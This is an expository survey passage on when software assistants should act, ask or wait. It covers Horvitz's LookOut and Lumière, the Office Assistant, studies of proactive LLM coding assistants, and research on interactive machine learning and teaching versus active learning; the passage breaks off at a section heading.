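The thresholds work only if the probability is *calibrated*, meaning that the user wants to schedule in about 80% of the emails to which the classifier gives 0.8. If the true share is 60%, LookOut still acts, because 0.8 is above the 0.75 threshold, but acting has an expected value of 0.6, while asking would have had an expected value of 0.72. An error does no harm if it leaves the probability on the correct side of both thresholds, so a rough estimate may be good enough for most emails.

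LookOut's probabilities may be too high, because half of its training messages were about scheduling and few inboxes contain that many. If only one email in ten concerned scheduling, a classifier calibrated on an even mixture would report 0.8 when the correct figure was about 0.31. With the thresholds above, LookOut would open the calendar when the probability barely justified asking. Horvitz reports no check of calibration. Further learning from the user's own mail should reduce this error, because LookOut stores irrelevant messages as well as relevant ones.

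Tang and colleagues point out that a system learning on the job sees how people react when it offers help, but usually can't find out whether they needed help when it offered none. If it learns only from reactions, it will come to offer help when people accept easily and miss others it could have helped. LookOut partly avoids this problem because a user who opens the calendar by hand after it has done nothing gives it evidence that help was needed. This evidence is crude, since people also open their calendars for reasons unrelated to the last email they read.

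### Whose utilities they are

LookOut came with default utilities, so at first it acted on its designers' idea of how bad an interruption is. Users could replace the defaults with their own values, but hardly anyone knows what number to give to the annoyance of a pointless question, and the number of judgments grows quickly with the number of actions and situations. *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog in Spoken Language Systems* (Horvitz and Paek, 2001) describes DeepListener, a program that handled spoken replies and was first used with LookOut. DeepListener chose among five actions in five situations, so Horvitz and Paek had to assess 25 utilities.

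They built tools to make it easier for users to set the utilities. The user ranks the outcomes from best to worst, then moves sliders to show how far apart they are. In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog*, Paek and Horvitz explain why one set of utilities would not suit every question. If the system mishears the answer to "Would you like to view the next email message?", the user loses a few seconds. If it mishears the answer to a question about wiping the computer and reinstalling the operating system, the damage is almost irreversible, so asking for confirmation is well worth the trouble. Neither paper reports whether people's settings matched how they felt when the system acted on them.

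Even a threshold set by the user can fail if it is based only on the probability that the user wants help. Tang and colleagues note that the value of acting also depends on what the system is about to do. Two emails might both have a probability of 0.8, but one names a day and an hour while the other mentions getting together sometime. LookOut is likely to create a correct appointment from the first email and a wrong one from the second, so a single threshold treats them too much alike. The week view partly solves this by showing the user's calendar for the week instead of creating an appointment that is likely to be wrong.

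Tang and colleagues also make a more fundamental change to Horvitz's rule by treating permission as a limit that no expected benefit can outweigh. Horvitz's rule uses expected utility, so a high enough probability that the user wants an action can justify it whenever the harm of being wrong is finite. If sending an email in the user's name without their consent is 99 times as bad as sending a wanted one is good, the rule allows the system to send it once the probability passes 0.99. In Tang and colleagues' model, the system keeps a record of what the user has verifiably allowed, and a guess that the user would agree doesn't count. When permission is unclear, the system may ask for it but may not act. The model also rules out any action with too high a chance of severe harm, however large its average benefit.

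This limit mattered little for LookOut, which left a draft on the screen for the user to save, but it matters a great deal for software that can send, buy or delete. A designer could try to get the same effect by assigning an enormous penalty to unauthorized actions, but the decision would then depend on the probability being accurate to several decimal places, a level of precision at which classifiers are least trustworthy.

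### What an answer is worth

Horvitz gives asking two fixed values, one for users who want the service and one for those who don't. These values don't specify what the system does with the reply. In the worked example, they depend on an unstated assumption that the reply reveals whether the user wants the service. If the user always answers truthfully and the system always understands, the system will act after a "yes", which is worth 1, and wait after a "no", which is worth 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 for the bother of the question gives 0.8 and 0.6, the values in the table.

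Spoken replies in 2000 were far less reliable than this. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes Presenter, a system for controlling PowerPoint slides by voice. In one example, the speaker says "I want to go back a slide" and the speech recognizer returns "Acrobat a side". When the system may mishear the answer this badly, asking a question is worth less than the fixed values suggest.

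Paek and Horvitz work out what a question is worth from the decisions its answer could change. For each possible answer, the system revises its probabilities and finds the best action. It averages the values of those actions, giving more weight to likelier answers, then subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. The result is the question's *value of information*. The question is worthwhile if this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

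When an email has a probability of 0.5, the system's best choice without asking is to wait, which is worth 0.55. A perfectly reliable answer would raise this to 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8, so the value of information is 0.35, well above the 0.2 penalty for asking. If the system gets the wrong answer one time in five, a "yes" raises the probability only to 0.8, so acting is worth 0.8. A "no" lowers it to 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.7. The average is 0.75, and the value of information falls to 0.20, which only equals the penalty. With this error rate, the system should ask only when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 when answers are perfect.

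The value of information is zero if no answer would change what the system does. At a probability of 0.05, even a "yes" from this unreliable exchange would raise it to only about 0.17, which is still far too low for the system to act, so it gains nothing by asking. A system that asked whenever it was unsure could ask questions like this one, whose answers would make no difference to its action.

The same calculation can choose between questions. Paek and Horvitz's Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for a front desk at Microsoft, separately estimated whether it had the visitor's attention, had recognized the words and had identified the request. When the most likely problem was recognizing the words, it asked the visitor to repeat them. When the words were clear but their meaning was uncertain, it could ask the visitor to confirm its best guess. If recognition problems continued, it could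 recommend a fix, such as a different microphone, instead of asking another question.

An action can also reveal what the user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the calculation to actions that the user can correct, by including the expected value of trying again after the correction. If LookOut opens the wrong week and the user moves to the right one, the correction shows which week the user wanted. When a mistake is easy to undo, a reasonable attempt may therefore be a better way to find out than asking. The case for asking first is strongest when the user can't reverse the action.

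### Deciding again after each reply

The threshold rule makes one decision per email, but in a conversation the system can make several. Horvitz and Paek describe a DeepListener session in which the user sat about four feet from a laptop in a noisy room. LookOut offered its service, and the user said "ummm" and then "okay". DeepListener recognized this with low confidence and asked for clarification. The user said "yes", which it also recognized with low confidence, but this time it went ahead because the two replies together made it likely enough that the user had agreed. A system that judged each reply separately would have asked again, perhaps indefinitely.

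Suppose the system starts with a 0.5 probability that a person wants the service, and is twice as likely to hear a faint "yes" from someone who wants it as from someone who doesn't. One faint "yes" raises the probability to 0.67, which is still in the range for asking. A second raises it to 0.8, which is above the threshold for acting.

Paek and Horvitz observe that a first request to repeat something does very little harm, but that by the second or third the harm seems to grow faster and faster as people lose patience. DeepListener let users draw this curve themselves. After enough failed attempts, the system's best action was to stop asking, tell the user its best guess at what they had said, and suggest a better way to answer. If the user kept correcting Presenter even though its speech recognizer reported high confidence, Presenter could lower the value it assigned to acting on its best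 guess in similar circumstances. This partly corrects for a badly calibrated probability while the conversation is still going on.

These systems looked only one step ahead. They picked the best next question and then calculated again, because an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions and answers, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Paek and Horvitz cite earlier work on medical diagnosis that found this a reasonable approximation. It can still fail when two answers are useful only together. For example, booking a meeting may require both the day and the hour, so asking for either one can appear worthless on its own.

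Looking ahead also makes waiting more attractive. When LookOut does nothing, it can still offer help a minute later, by which time the user may have opened the calendar or moved on to another message. Tang and colleagues therefore compare the value of acting now with the value of waiting and making the best choices afterwards. A system that instead compares acting now with never acting will tend to step in too early.

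More recently, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested value-of-information calculations with language models in *Value of Information*. They prompted a model to estimate the probability of each possible user intention and to predict how the user would answer each candidate question. Their agent then asked the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acted if no question's value exceeded its penalty. They compared it with agents that asked questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, and with agents that asked a fixed number of questions. The tasks were guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best of the tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

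The details support Horvitz's point that a threshold has to change with the penalties involved. In one set of runs, correctly identifying an animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. When each question took 0.01 off the score, the best alternative to the value-of-information agent was one that asked until it was 90% confident, but when each question took off 0.10, the best alternative stopped at 50%. The value-of-information agent adjusted without any tuning. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative.

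It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs should not lose on average by following this rule, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnosis, the task with the most at stake, than for guessing animals. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but someone still has to set the penalty for a question relative to the value of a correct diagnosis. They set it themselves and made it the same for every question, which leaves out the growing impatience that Paek and Horvitz had tried to represent.

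### What the 1999 paper leaves untested

Horvitz's derivation is sound if its premises hold, but he reports no controlled test showing that LookOut helped the people who used it. The only user data in the paper are measurements of how long several users read a message before turning to the calendar, which he collected so that LookOut could make its offers at a suitable moment. He gives no figures for how accurate the classifier was on new mail, how often people accepted its offers, or whether they arranged meetings any faster. He says that LookOut reduces the number of steps in scheduling, which follows from its design, but this leaves out the time people spend dealing with unwanted offers.

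Horvitz and Paek illustrate DeepListener with sample sessions in which its calculation produces sensible behavior, but they say that systematic tests against an ordinary speech system were still under way. Microsoft was confident enough in LookOut to feature it in a national television commercial, in which Horvitz demonstrated the program himself, but the commercial wasn't a test of how well the program worked.

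LookOut's manual mode offered the same scheduling help as its automatic mode, but without the guessing. Researchers could have given some people the automatic version and others the manual one, then compared their speed, mistakes and annoyance. Without such a test, the paper can't show that carefully calculated guesses worked any better than a well-placed button, which is what Shneiderman would have wanted to know.

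## When unrequested help is worth the interruption

Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting needs a number for the harm an interruption does, which changes from moment to moment. Research on software developers suggests what causes this harm. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites Solingen and colleagues, who describe an interruption as a process in which a developer stops the planned work, deals with the interruption, and then returns to where the work broke off. Parnin and colleagues found that developers spend a lot of time rebuilding context after an interruption, which leads to errors and frustration. Even a correct suggestion can interrupt a developer in this way, so its benefit to the user has to outweigh the harm of the interruption.

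### How long LookOut waited

LookOut timed its offers using Horvitz's measurements of how long people read a message before turning to the calendar. This time increased with message length, roughly following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for short messages, steep for medium ones and nearly flat again for long ones. Horvitz published data for one user, covering messages of up to about 2,500 bytes, or some 400 words, and waits of up to about 10 seconds. He doesn't explain why the curve levels off. People may skim long messages, or find the proposed date before they reach the end.

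LookOut came with a default delay based on these measurements. It could also learn a user's pattern by recording the length of each message and the time before scheduling, then fitting a line made of several straight segments. Users could instead set a fixed delay. Horvitz describes two ways to combine the delay with the decision about whether to help. A designer can let the value of each outcome change as the user reads, or make the decision first and then delay the offer until the user is probably ready.

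The moment when someone opens the calendar is only a stand-in for the moment when they would welcome an offer. But the measurements show that the action threshold alone is not enough to decide when to offer help. In all of these cases, the user went on to schedule something. A perfect classifier could have predicted this as soon as the message opened, but an offer at that moment would still have interrupted someone who was reading.

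Horvitz and others at Microsoft later applied the idea to interruptions in general. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, by Horvitz and Apacible, presents methods for learning the expected cost of an interruption from data. *BusyBody* describes a system that occasionally asked people how interruptible they felt, then learned to predict their answers from their computer activity, their meetings, the time of day and whether a conversation was going on. The system used these predictions to decide how to handle incoming notifications. Training it also interrupts people, because it has to ask them these questions.

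### How Lumière guessed what users needed

LookOut had to recognize a single goal. In the earlier Lumière project, which began at Microsoft Research in 1993, Horvitz and his colleagues tried to recognize any problem a person might have with a spreadsheet. They first used "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software, to find out whether human experts could do this (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, *The Lumière Project*). People with different levels of skill worked on tasks in Microsoft Excel, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. In another room, an expert who did not know the tasks watched a copy of the screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor beside the user.

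The experts could often work out what users were trying to do, but they were usually unsure and sometimes confused at first. Their wrong advice did more damage than one might expect, because users read it carefully and often tried out the features it mentioned, even though they knew the system was experimental. The expert then took their use of those features as proof of a correct guess and sent more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts gave advice less often and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x"). Horvitz and colleagues report these observations without counts of participants or errors.

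The studies also suggested that users who needed help tended to search through menus, undo a recent action, or stop suddenly after a period of activity. The researchers put such signs into a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. In one small part of the network, a user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to have just searched several menus. The user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect the chance that help is welcome. A distraction unrelated to the task can also cause a pause.

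Invented numbers can illustrate how the network combines evidence. Suppose a user would welcome help at 10% of moments, and pauses at 60% of those moments but at only 20% of the others. A pause then raises the probability that help is welcome from 10% to 25%. Suppose the user has also just searched several menus, which happens at 50% of the moments when help is welcome and at 10% of the rest. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to about 63%. But a pause counts for much less if the phone has just rung, because the call could explain it. Evidence also counts for less as it ages, and the experts who helped build the model estimated how quickly, sometimes as a half-life measured in user actions.

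The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and recognized about 600 terms in typed questions. When the user typed a question, it combined evidence from the words with evidence from recent actions. It also estimated the probability that the user would like help, and if this passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with suggestions. The window had a "volume control", a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which moved the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it disappeared with a short apology, and the prototype did not offer help again until its best guesses had changed. The prototype could also track a user's difficulties in the background and recommend reading at the end of the session, which avoided interrupting the user's work.

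### What the Office Assistant kept and dropped

In January 1997 Microsoft shipped Office 97 with the Office Assistant, a cartoon character best known as the paper clip that people came to call Clippy. Microsoft had built the Assistant on Lumière research, but it differed from the Lumière prototype in the parts that mattered most for interruptions.

The Assistant kept the Bayesian analysis of users' questions and extended it to thousands of possible goals in each Office program, though with shallower models. It still used the current document and view, but it kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate the user's competence. It used only a few simple, recent actions, whereas the prototype had looked for patterns over time, and it no longer combined those actions with the words of a question. The Office team also left out the part for deciding when to offer unrequested help, so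 the Bayesian inferences reached users only when they asked for help.

Yet the Assistant did offer unrequested help, which by two accounts did not come from the Bayesian model. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character to the front of the screen with tips. On hearing the plan, his group had worried that this would distract people, and had hoped that later versions would use the group's own method, with windows that users would not have to dismiss. A journalist, writing more harshly in Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), called the periodic tips "essentially randomly generated".

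### Bad guesses or uninvited help

One explanation for the Assistant's unpopularity is that it guessed badly, and Horvitz's account supports this. He and Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, told Salon in 1997 that most complaints were due to an immature version. Both had an interest in saying so, but the technical record partly supports them. The Assistant showed tips without estimating whether anyone needed them, so it was a poor test of whether such estimates work.

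The other explanation is that people don't want uninvited help, even from a competent source. The Wizard of Oz studies offer some support for this, since the helpers were human experts, probably better at guessing than any software of the time, and they still misled users. But this happened when they guessed wrong, so the studies don't show how users would have reacted to correct advice they hadn't asked for.

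The complaints in Salon don't settle the matter either. Users called the Assistant "obnoxious" and "too cutesy", and one who had clicked the Help button was irritated by the character's winking and grinning, a complaint about help the user had requested. Sinofsky said that most feedback was very positive and that complaints posted online were not representative. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the shipped Assistant with a version that had Lumière's timing and no cartoon. Users got the character, the poor timing and the interruptions together, so the Assistant's reputation is weak evidence about any one of them.

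### The same model with and without initiative

Language models have made a better test possible, because researchers can compare a version that waits for questions with one that offers help unprompted, both built on the same model. Pu and colleagues ran such a test with 18 computer science students, who each wrote three small Python programs with three assistants running on GPT-4. The first assistant answered only when prompted. The second also sent messages and edited the code unprompted. The third did the same, but it also showed its current action and its position in the file, marked by a moving cursor, and could attach conversations to particular lines.

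The students understood the proactive assistants' contributions faster, spending an average of 19.8 seconds interpreting each response from the plain version and 18.7 from the one with a visible cursor, compared with 34.5 for the prompted assistant. But they also felt much more disrupted. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the prompted assistant, 4.61 for the plain proactive one and 3.78 for the one with the cursor. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and related features eased the disruption, and several students said so too, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. Despite the time saved on each response, the students did not finish their tasks significantly faster with any of the assistants.

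Pu and colleagues used earlier research on interruptions to decide when their assistants should step in. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iqbal, Bailey and colleagues showed in 2005 that mental workload falls at the boundaries between tasks, which makes these good moments to interrupt. The assistants therefore stepped in when a student ran the program, pasted several lines or finished a block of code. They also responded to comments in the code, to text that stayed selected, and to 30 seconds without activity.

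Of 398 unrequested interventions, students used 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They used 73% of the interventions triggered by pasting code and 67% of those triggered by running the program. Finishing a block of code is also a boundary, but it worked badly as a trigger because the assistant often just acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else. Students ignored about half of these messages, so a boundary seems to help only if the assistant has something useful to say.

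Inactivity was also a poor trigger. Pu and colleagues had treated it as a sign of low mental workload, but students who stopped typing were often thinking hard and preferred to try the problem themselves first. Lumière's network had used a pause as evidence that help was welcome. A pause may well show that someone is stuck, but they may also be concentrating, which is when an interruption does the most harm.

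The students complained less about interruptions while debugging, which made up 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. Pu and colleagues also stress that the most disruptions (33%) came while students were writing new code, but that stage made up 38% of interactions, so disruptions were not unusually frequent there.

### When more suggestions made people like them less

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, found clearer gains with 65 students. Each student spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants, all using GPT-4o. The standard version waited until the student had stopped typing for 5 seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or interaction. It then showed up to three one-line summaries that the student could expand or ignore. It offered help immediately if the student's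 program produced an error. Another version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. A "persistent" version cut the 20-second wait to 5 seconds, showed five suggestions, and lacked some of the model's instructions for choosing them.

All three versions raised the share of test cases that students' programs passed, by 18% for the standard version and about 12% for the other two. The versions differed far more in how many students preferred them to the ordinary chat assistant. The share was 90% for the standard version and 80% for the version with previews, but only 47% for the persistent version, which some students called "distracting" and "annoying". Students opened more suggestions per task with the persistent version than with the standard one (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although neither difference was statistically significant.

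The gain over ordinary chat overstates what initiative contributed, because the proactive assistants could see the student's code and the chat assistant could not. One student said the chat assistant was nearly useless for this reason. A fairer baseline would be an assistant that could see the code but waited for a question. The drop in preference between the standard and persistent versions does not have this problem, because both could see the code. It is still hard to attribute the drop to frequency alone, since Chen and colleagues also changed the number of suggestions and the model's instructions. But it is good evidence that an assistant can annoy people even when it helps them do more.

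### Five days in professional work

Students in a 20-minute session can't easily switch to other work or lose track of a large project. Kuo and colleagues, two of whom work for the software company JetBrains, tested proactive suggestions with 15 professional developers who did their usual work for five days in the company's Fleet editor. The assistant could suggest improvements to code quality after a developer gave the editor an ambiguous instruction, rejected an edit the AI had proposed, or made a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history.

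| Moment of the offer | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not stated |
| After an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said that after a commit they were still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code. Another said that offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, which fits the earlier work on boundaries. But the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review new code, while after a rejected edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned its help down. Showing the same suggestion at random moments would separate the effect of timing from that of content.

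The developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion in sessions the assistant had started, compared with 101.4 seconds in sessions they had started themselves. The assistant's own suggestions were mostly ready-made changes to the code, whereas 42% of the suggestions in the developers' sessions were example snippets, which take more work to adapt, so the difference does not show that unrequested help is easier to understand. The statistical test is also doubtful, because it is meant for matched pairs and Kuo and colleagues applied it to randomly drawn sessions.

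Two-thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% rated them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The number of machines in active use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Kuo and colleagues point out that the rate at which people opened suggestions stayed stable, but those who found the assistant most annoying may have been the first to stop using it.

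### What better inference can and can't remove

Much recent work tries to predict when to offer help as well as whether the user needs it. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds code suggestions when a developer types quickly, corrects a lot of text or runs into many errors. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes one that adjusts the delay before a suggestion according to how developers respond, to reduce the number they dismiss without reading. Both resemble LookOut's learned delay but use more signals.

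Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *DiscussLLM*, trained a language model to follow a group discussion and stay silent until it had something useful to add. On turns that called for silence, the model stayed silent 82% of the time before training and 97% afterwards. A model that never spoke would score 100% on this measure, which leaves out the harder problem of speaking when it would help. Before this training, the same model had written all the discussions, with exactly one useful intervention in each. No people took part, so the study could not test whether they would find the interruptions annoying.

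Better inference should reduce the harm from wrong advice like that given by the Lumière experts, and it may improve the timing of interruptions. The students in Pu and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments used models weaker than today's, so some of their complaints about irrelevant suggestions may be out of date. But even with stronger models, people would still need time to read a suggestion and return to work. Pu and colleagues' students felt more disrupted by a proactive assistant than by a prompted one running on the same model, and LookOut's users wanted to finish reading even when they were about to open the calendar.

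People also differ in how much interruption they will accept. Some students in Chen and colleagues' study asked for a way to turn proactive help off or change its frequency, which Lumière's slider had offered. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one developer wanted a review after every commit, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing the offer. A single default would not suit both developers, however well the assistant understood their code.

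## How people teach a learning system, and who should choose the examples

An assistant that suited both developers would have to learn from each of them, so its users would also be its teachers. In ordinary machine learning, specialists do most of the teaching. They collect the data, choose the features (the measurable properties a model uses) and adjust the algorithm, while people who know the subject occasionally comment on the results. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, describe a project that grouped proteins by structure. The specialists showed a grouping to biochemists at a meeting, and the biochemists might object that a cluster was too small or that two proteins did not belong together. The specialists then adjusted the settings and recomputed everything for the next meeting. This was so slow that they eventually developed algorithms that let people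 try many groupings in one sitting.

Their later approach is an example of interactive machine learning, which Amershi and colleagues define by how the model changes. Updates are *rapid* (they immediately follow the input), *focused* (each one affects only a particular aspect of the model) and *incremental* (no single update changes the model drastically). People with no training in machine learning can then steer a model by trial and error, since they see what each input did and a bad input does little damage.

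In the course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox adds that the person must intend the input as teaching. LookOut would fail this test when it saved a message because the user had opened the calendar after reading it. It learned from the user, who was only trying to schedule a meeting. A deliberate teacher can choose examples with the learner in mind, and may choose them well or badly.

### One round of Crayons

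Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University brought the term "interactive machine learning" into HCI with *Interactive machine learning* (2003) and a program called Crayons. They built Crayons for designers who wanted a computer to respond to something in a camera's view, such as a hand, but could not write image-processing code. These designers needed a pixel classifier, which decides whether each pixel belongs to, say, skin or background.

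In Fails and Olsen's example, a designer starts with a photograph of a hand. She paints a few strokes over the skin and a few over the background, and each painted pixel becomes a labeled example. Crayons trains a classifier on these pixels, applies it to the whole image and shows her the result. The first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so she paints over some of the skin it missed. The second classifier finds most of the hand but also labels parts of the background as skin. She corrects those parts too, and after a few rounds she has a working skin classifier.

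These rounds are useful only if training is fast, and most machine learning at the time did not need fast training. Researchers typically assumed that they had a few carefully chosen features and limited data, and that training could take a few days. Fails and Olsen could not make these assumptions. Designers did not know which features would matter, so Crayons used more than 150 for each pixel and let the algorithm find the three to fifteen that a particular problem needed. Training data grew quickly, since 20 images of 77,000 pixels each contain more than 1.5 million possible examples. Fails and Olsen say in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* that they modified traditional algorithms to respond quickly enough.

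Designers usually painted only about 100,000 pixels, because they painted where the classifier was wrong. In user studies, most people said they looked for the parts of the image that it had misclassified. The display showed them these errors, so they chose informative examples without anyone explaining the algorithm to them.

*Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a later thesis from the same university, points out that Crayons gave users no guidance on which pixels to label or when they had finished. The thesis tests seven ways for the program to suggest pixels itself, which would move part of the choice from the person to the program.

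### Musicians who changed along with the model

Musicians who used Wekinator, a program by Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), were often less sure of what they were aiming for than Crayons users, who already knew what a hand looked like. Amershi and colleagues describe how Wekinator turns gestures into a musical instrument. A musician might hold an arm in one position in front of a webcam and pair it with a sound, then do the same for other positions. A neural network learns from these pairs and produces sounds for the positions in between. The musician tests the result by moving and listening, and adds more examples if it sounds wrong.

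Students who used Wekinator in a course on music and computing learned to recognize noise in their own examples and to give the program clearer ones. Some also changed their goals to fit what they found the model could do. A professional cellist training Wekinator to recognize her bowing discovered from the model's errors that her technique was less precise than she had believed.

This makes it hard to evaluate such a system separately from its user. If a student ends up with an instrument she likes, the model may have learned her gestures, she may have learned to make gestures that the model can tell apart, or she may have settled for a different instrument. A test on a fixed set of recorded gestures would miss the last two possibilities. (People's goals also shift in other kinds of work with learning systems, as a later section describes.)

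### Why researchers assume an oracle

In Crayons and Wekinator, the person chooses the examples. An active learning system selects them itself, often by picking the unlabeled example whose label it predicts with the least confidence, and a person then labels them. The theory treats this person as an *oracle*, who answers every question correctly and with the same effort.

The assumption is useful, although nobody thinks that real people behave exactly like this. It lets researchers judge a learning method solely by the number of labels it needs, so they can prove how many questions are enough and compare methods on the same scale. They can also experiment without recruiting anyone, by hiding the labels in an existing dataset and revealing each one when the learner requests it. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz note in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010) that most of the reported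 gains from active learning come from automated oracles.

The gains can be very large. Suppose a program has a list of 1,023 apartments sorted by rent and needs to learn which ones someone can afford. There is a single cut-off somewhere in the list, so there are 1,024 possibilities, including that the person can afford all of the apartments or none. If the program asks about the middle apartment, either answer rules out half of these possibilities and leaves 512. Asking about the middle of what remains leaves 256, and after ten questions only one is left. If the program asked about apartments at random, it would need about 683 answers on average to cover both apartments next to the cut-off.

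The person could do better still by pointing out the most expensive apartment she can afford and the cheapest one she can't. These two examples are enough if she knows that the program is looking for a single cut-off. With a million apartments, the program would need to ask 20 questions, but she would still need only two examples, because she already knows the cut-off and the program has to search for it.

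Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, use a similar cut-off on a line to argue that researchers should try to beat active learning through better teaching. They also simulated a teacher for a program that sorted emails into two newsgroups. At each step, the simulated teacher tried every available example and gave the program the one that helped it most. The program learned faster this way than by active learning. Few people could teach like that, since they would have to test the whole collection before giving each example, but the simulation shows that there are better sets of examples than the ones an active learner picks for itself.

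### Teaching first and asking afterwards

People can also choose much less useful examples than an active learner would. Someone who points only to cheap apartments will never show the program where the price cut-off is, no matter how many she picks. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) analyzes a simple way to benefit from good teachers without depending on them. The person chooses examples first, and the learner then selects others that it still can't classify with confidence for the person to label.

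Their analysis compares the *teaching dimension* (TD), the smallest number of examples that can identify what the person has in mind, with AL, the number of questions an active learner needs. For the apartments, TD is 2 and AL is 10. TD can never be larger than AL. When an active learner finishes, its questions and their answers form a set of examples that identifies the target, so the smallest such set can't be any bigger.

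Under their procedure, the person may give up to TD examples and can stop sooner. The learner then starts active learning from whatever it has received. If the person teaches perfectly, the total is TD. If all of her examples are useless, the learner has to do its full search afterwards, so the total is at most

TD + AL ≤ 2 × AL.

The number of labels needed is therefore never more than twice that of active learning alone. For the apartments, it is between 2 and 12, compared with 10 if the program chooses all the examples. If the person chooses them all, there is no upper limit, because she may never pick examples that show the cut-off.

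An imperfect teacher can still save the learner a lot of work. Suppose the person also refuses very cheap apartments and accepts only a narrow range of rents. An active learner has to query apartments all over the list until it happens to find an acceptable one, before it can search efficiently for the two edges of the range. If she starts by naming one acceptable apartment, the learner can skip that first search, which helps most when acceptable examples are rare.

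Suh and colleagues tested the procedure with 481 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants taught an imaginary robot which car prices they would accept. Some had a single limit of $19,000, with cars priced between $10,000 and $30,000. Others would accept only prices from $1,260 to $1,360, with cars priced between $500 and $1,500. The results below are for people who received no advice on how to teach.

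| | Single limit | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest examples that suffice | 2 | 4 |
| Labels when the robot chose them all | 14 | 26 |
| Average labels when the person taught first | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| People who stopped too early when they chose every example | 39.5% | 59.5% |

The average results support the procedure better than its guarantee does, since the guarantee still allows it to need twice as many labels. On average, letting the person teach first roughly halved the number of labels, and every participant's total stayed within the bounds the theory predicted. Half of the participants teaching a single limit did so perfectly, as did 12 of the 31 teaching a price range.

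The procedure also stopped people from giving too many examples. Of the participants who had a single limit and chose every example themselves, 20 began with the two ideal prices, but 8 of these 20 then added more. In a pilot test, one person gave the four ideal examples for a price range and then listed every acceptable price inside it.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee treats every label as equal effort, but choosing a price was much harder than answering a question about one. In the price-range task, people gave 2.8 labels a minute when they chose the examples and 17.3 when the robot did. At those rates, four chosen examples take about as long as 25 answers, so even a perfect teacher would save almost no time over the robot's 26 questions. People in fact spent about a minute on the task either way. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to be worse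 when examples are more complicated than a single number.

The theory also assumes that every answer is correct. When each answer rules out half the possibilities, a single error can make the learner discard the half that contains the truth. People gave the wrong label 4% of the time when the robot chose the price and 2.2% when they chose it themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to prices they hadn't picked.

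To match the theory, the researchers excluded the 59 participants who made any labeling mistake, 46 of them in the price-range task. This left 20 people in the group that had answered all 26 of the robot's questions about a price range, and 37 in the group that had chosen all of its own examples. The people with the most questions to answer were probably the most likely to be excluded. The results therefore apply to careful teachers, but a practical system would have to tolerate mistakes.

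The procedure works best when the designer understands the teacher's part and the teacher understands the learner's. The designer has to know the teaching dimension to decide when the teacher's turn should end. This is easy to work out for a single cut-off, but not for most things people want to teach. The teacher has to know what the learner assumes. Some participants with a single limit thought the robot was learning a range, so they also gave it the lowest price they would accept. Others added a typical price from the middle of the range, which might help a human pupil but gave this robot no new information.

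Suh and colleagues corrected some of these misunderstandings. They showed some participants ideal examples for other price limits, and gave others in the price-range task a step-by-step explanation with short quizzes. More people taught perfectly after either form of help, and the explanation worked better than the examples alone. Some who saw only the examples said they had simply copied the pattern.

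Finally, the analysis assumes that the target stays fixed throughout the lesson. This held for the car prices, which the researchers had assigned, but not for the Wekinator students who changed their goals as they taught.

### A robot that asks questions

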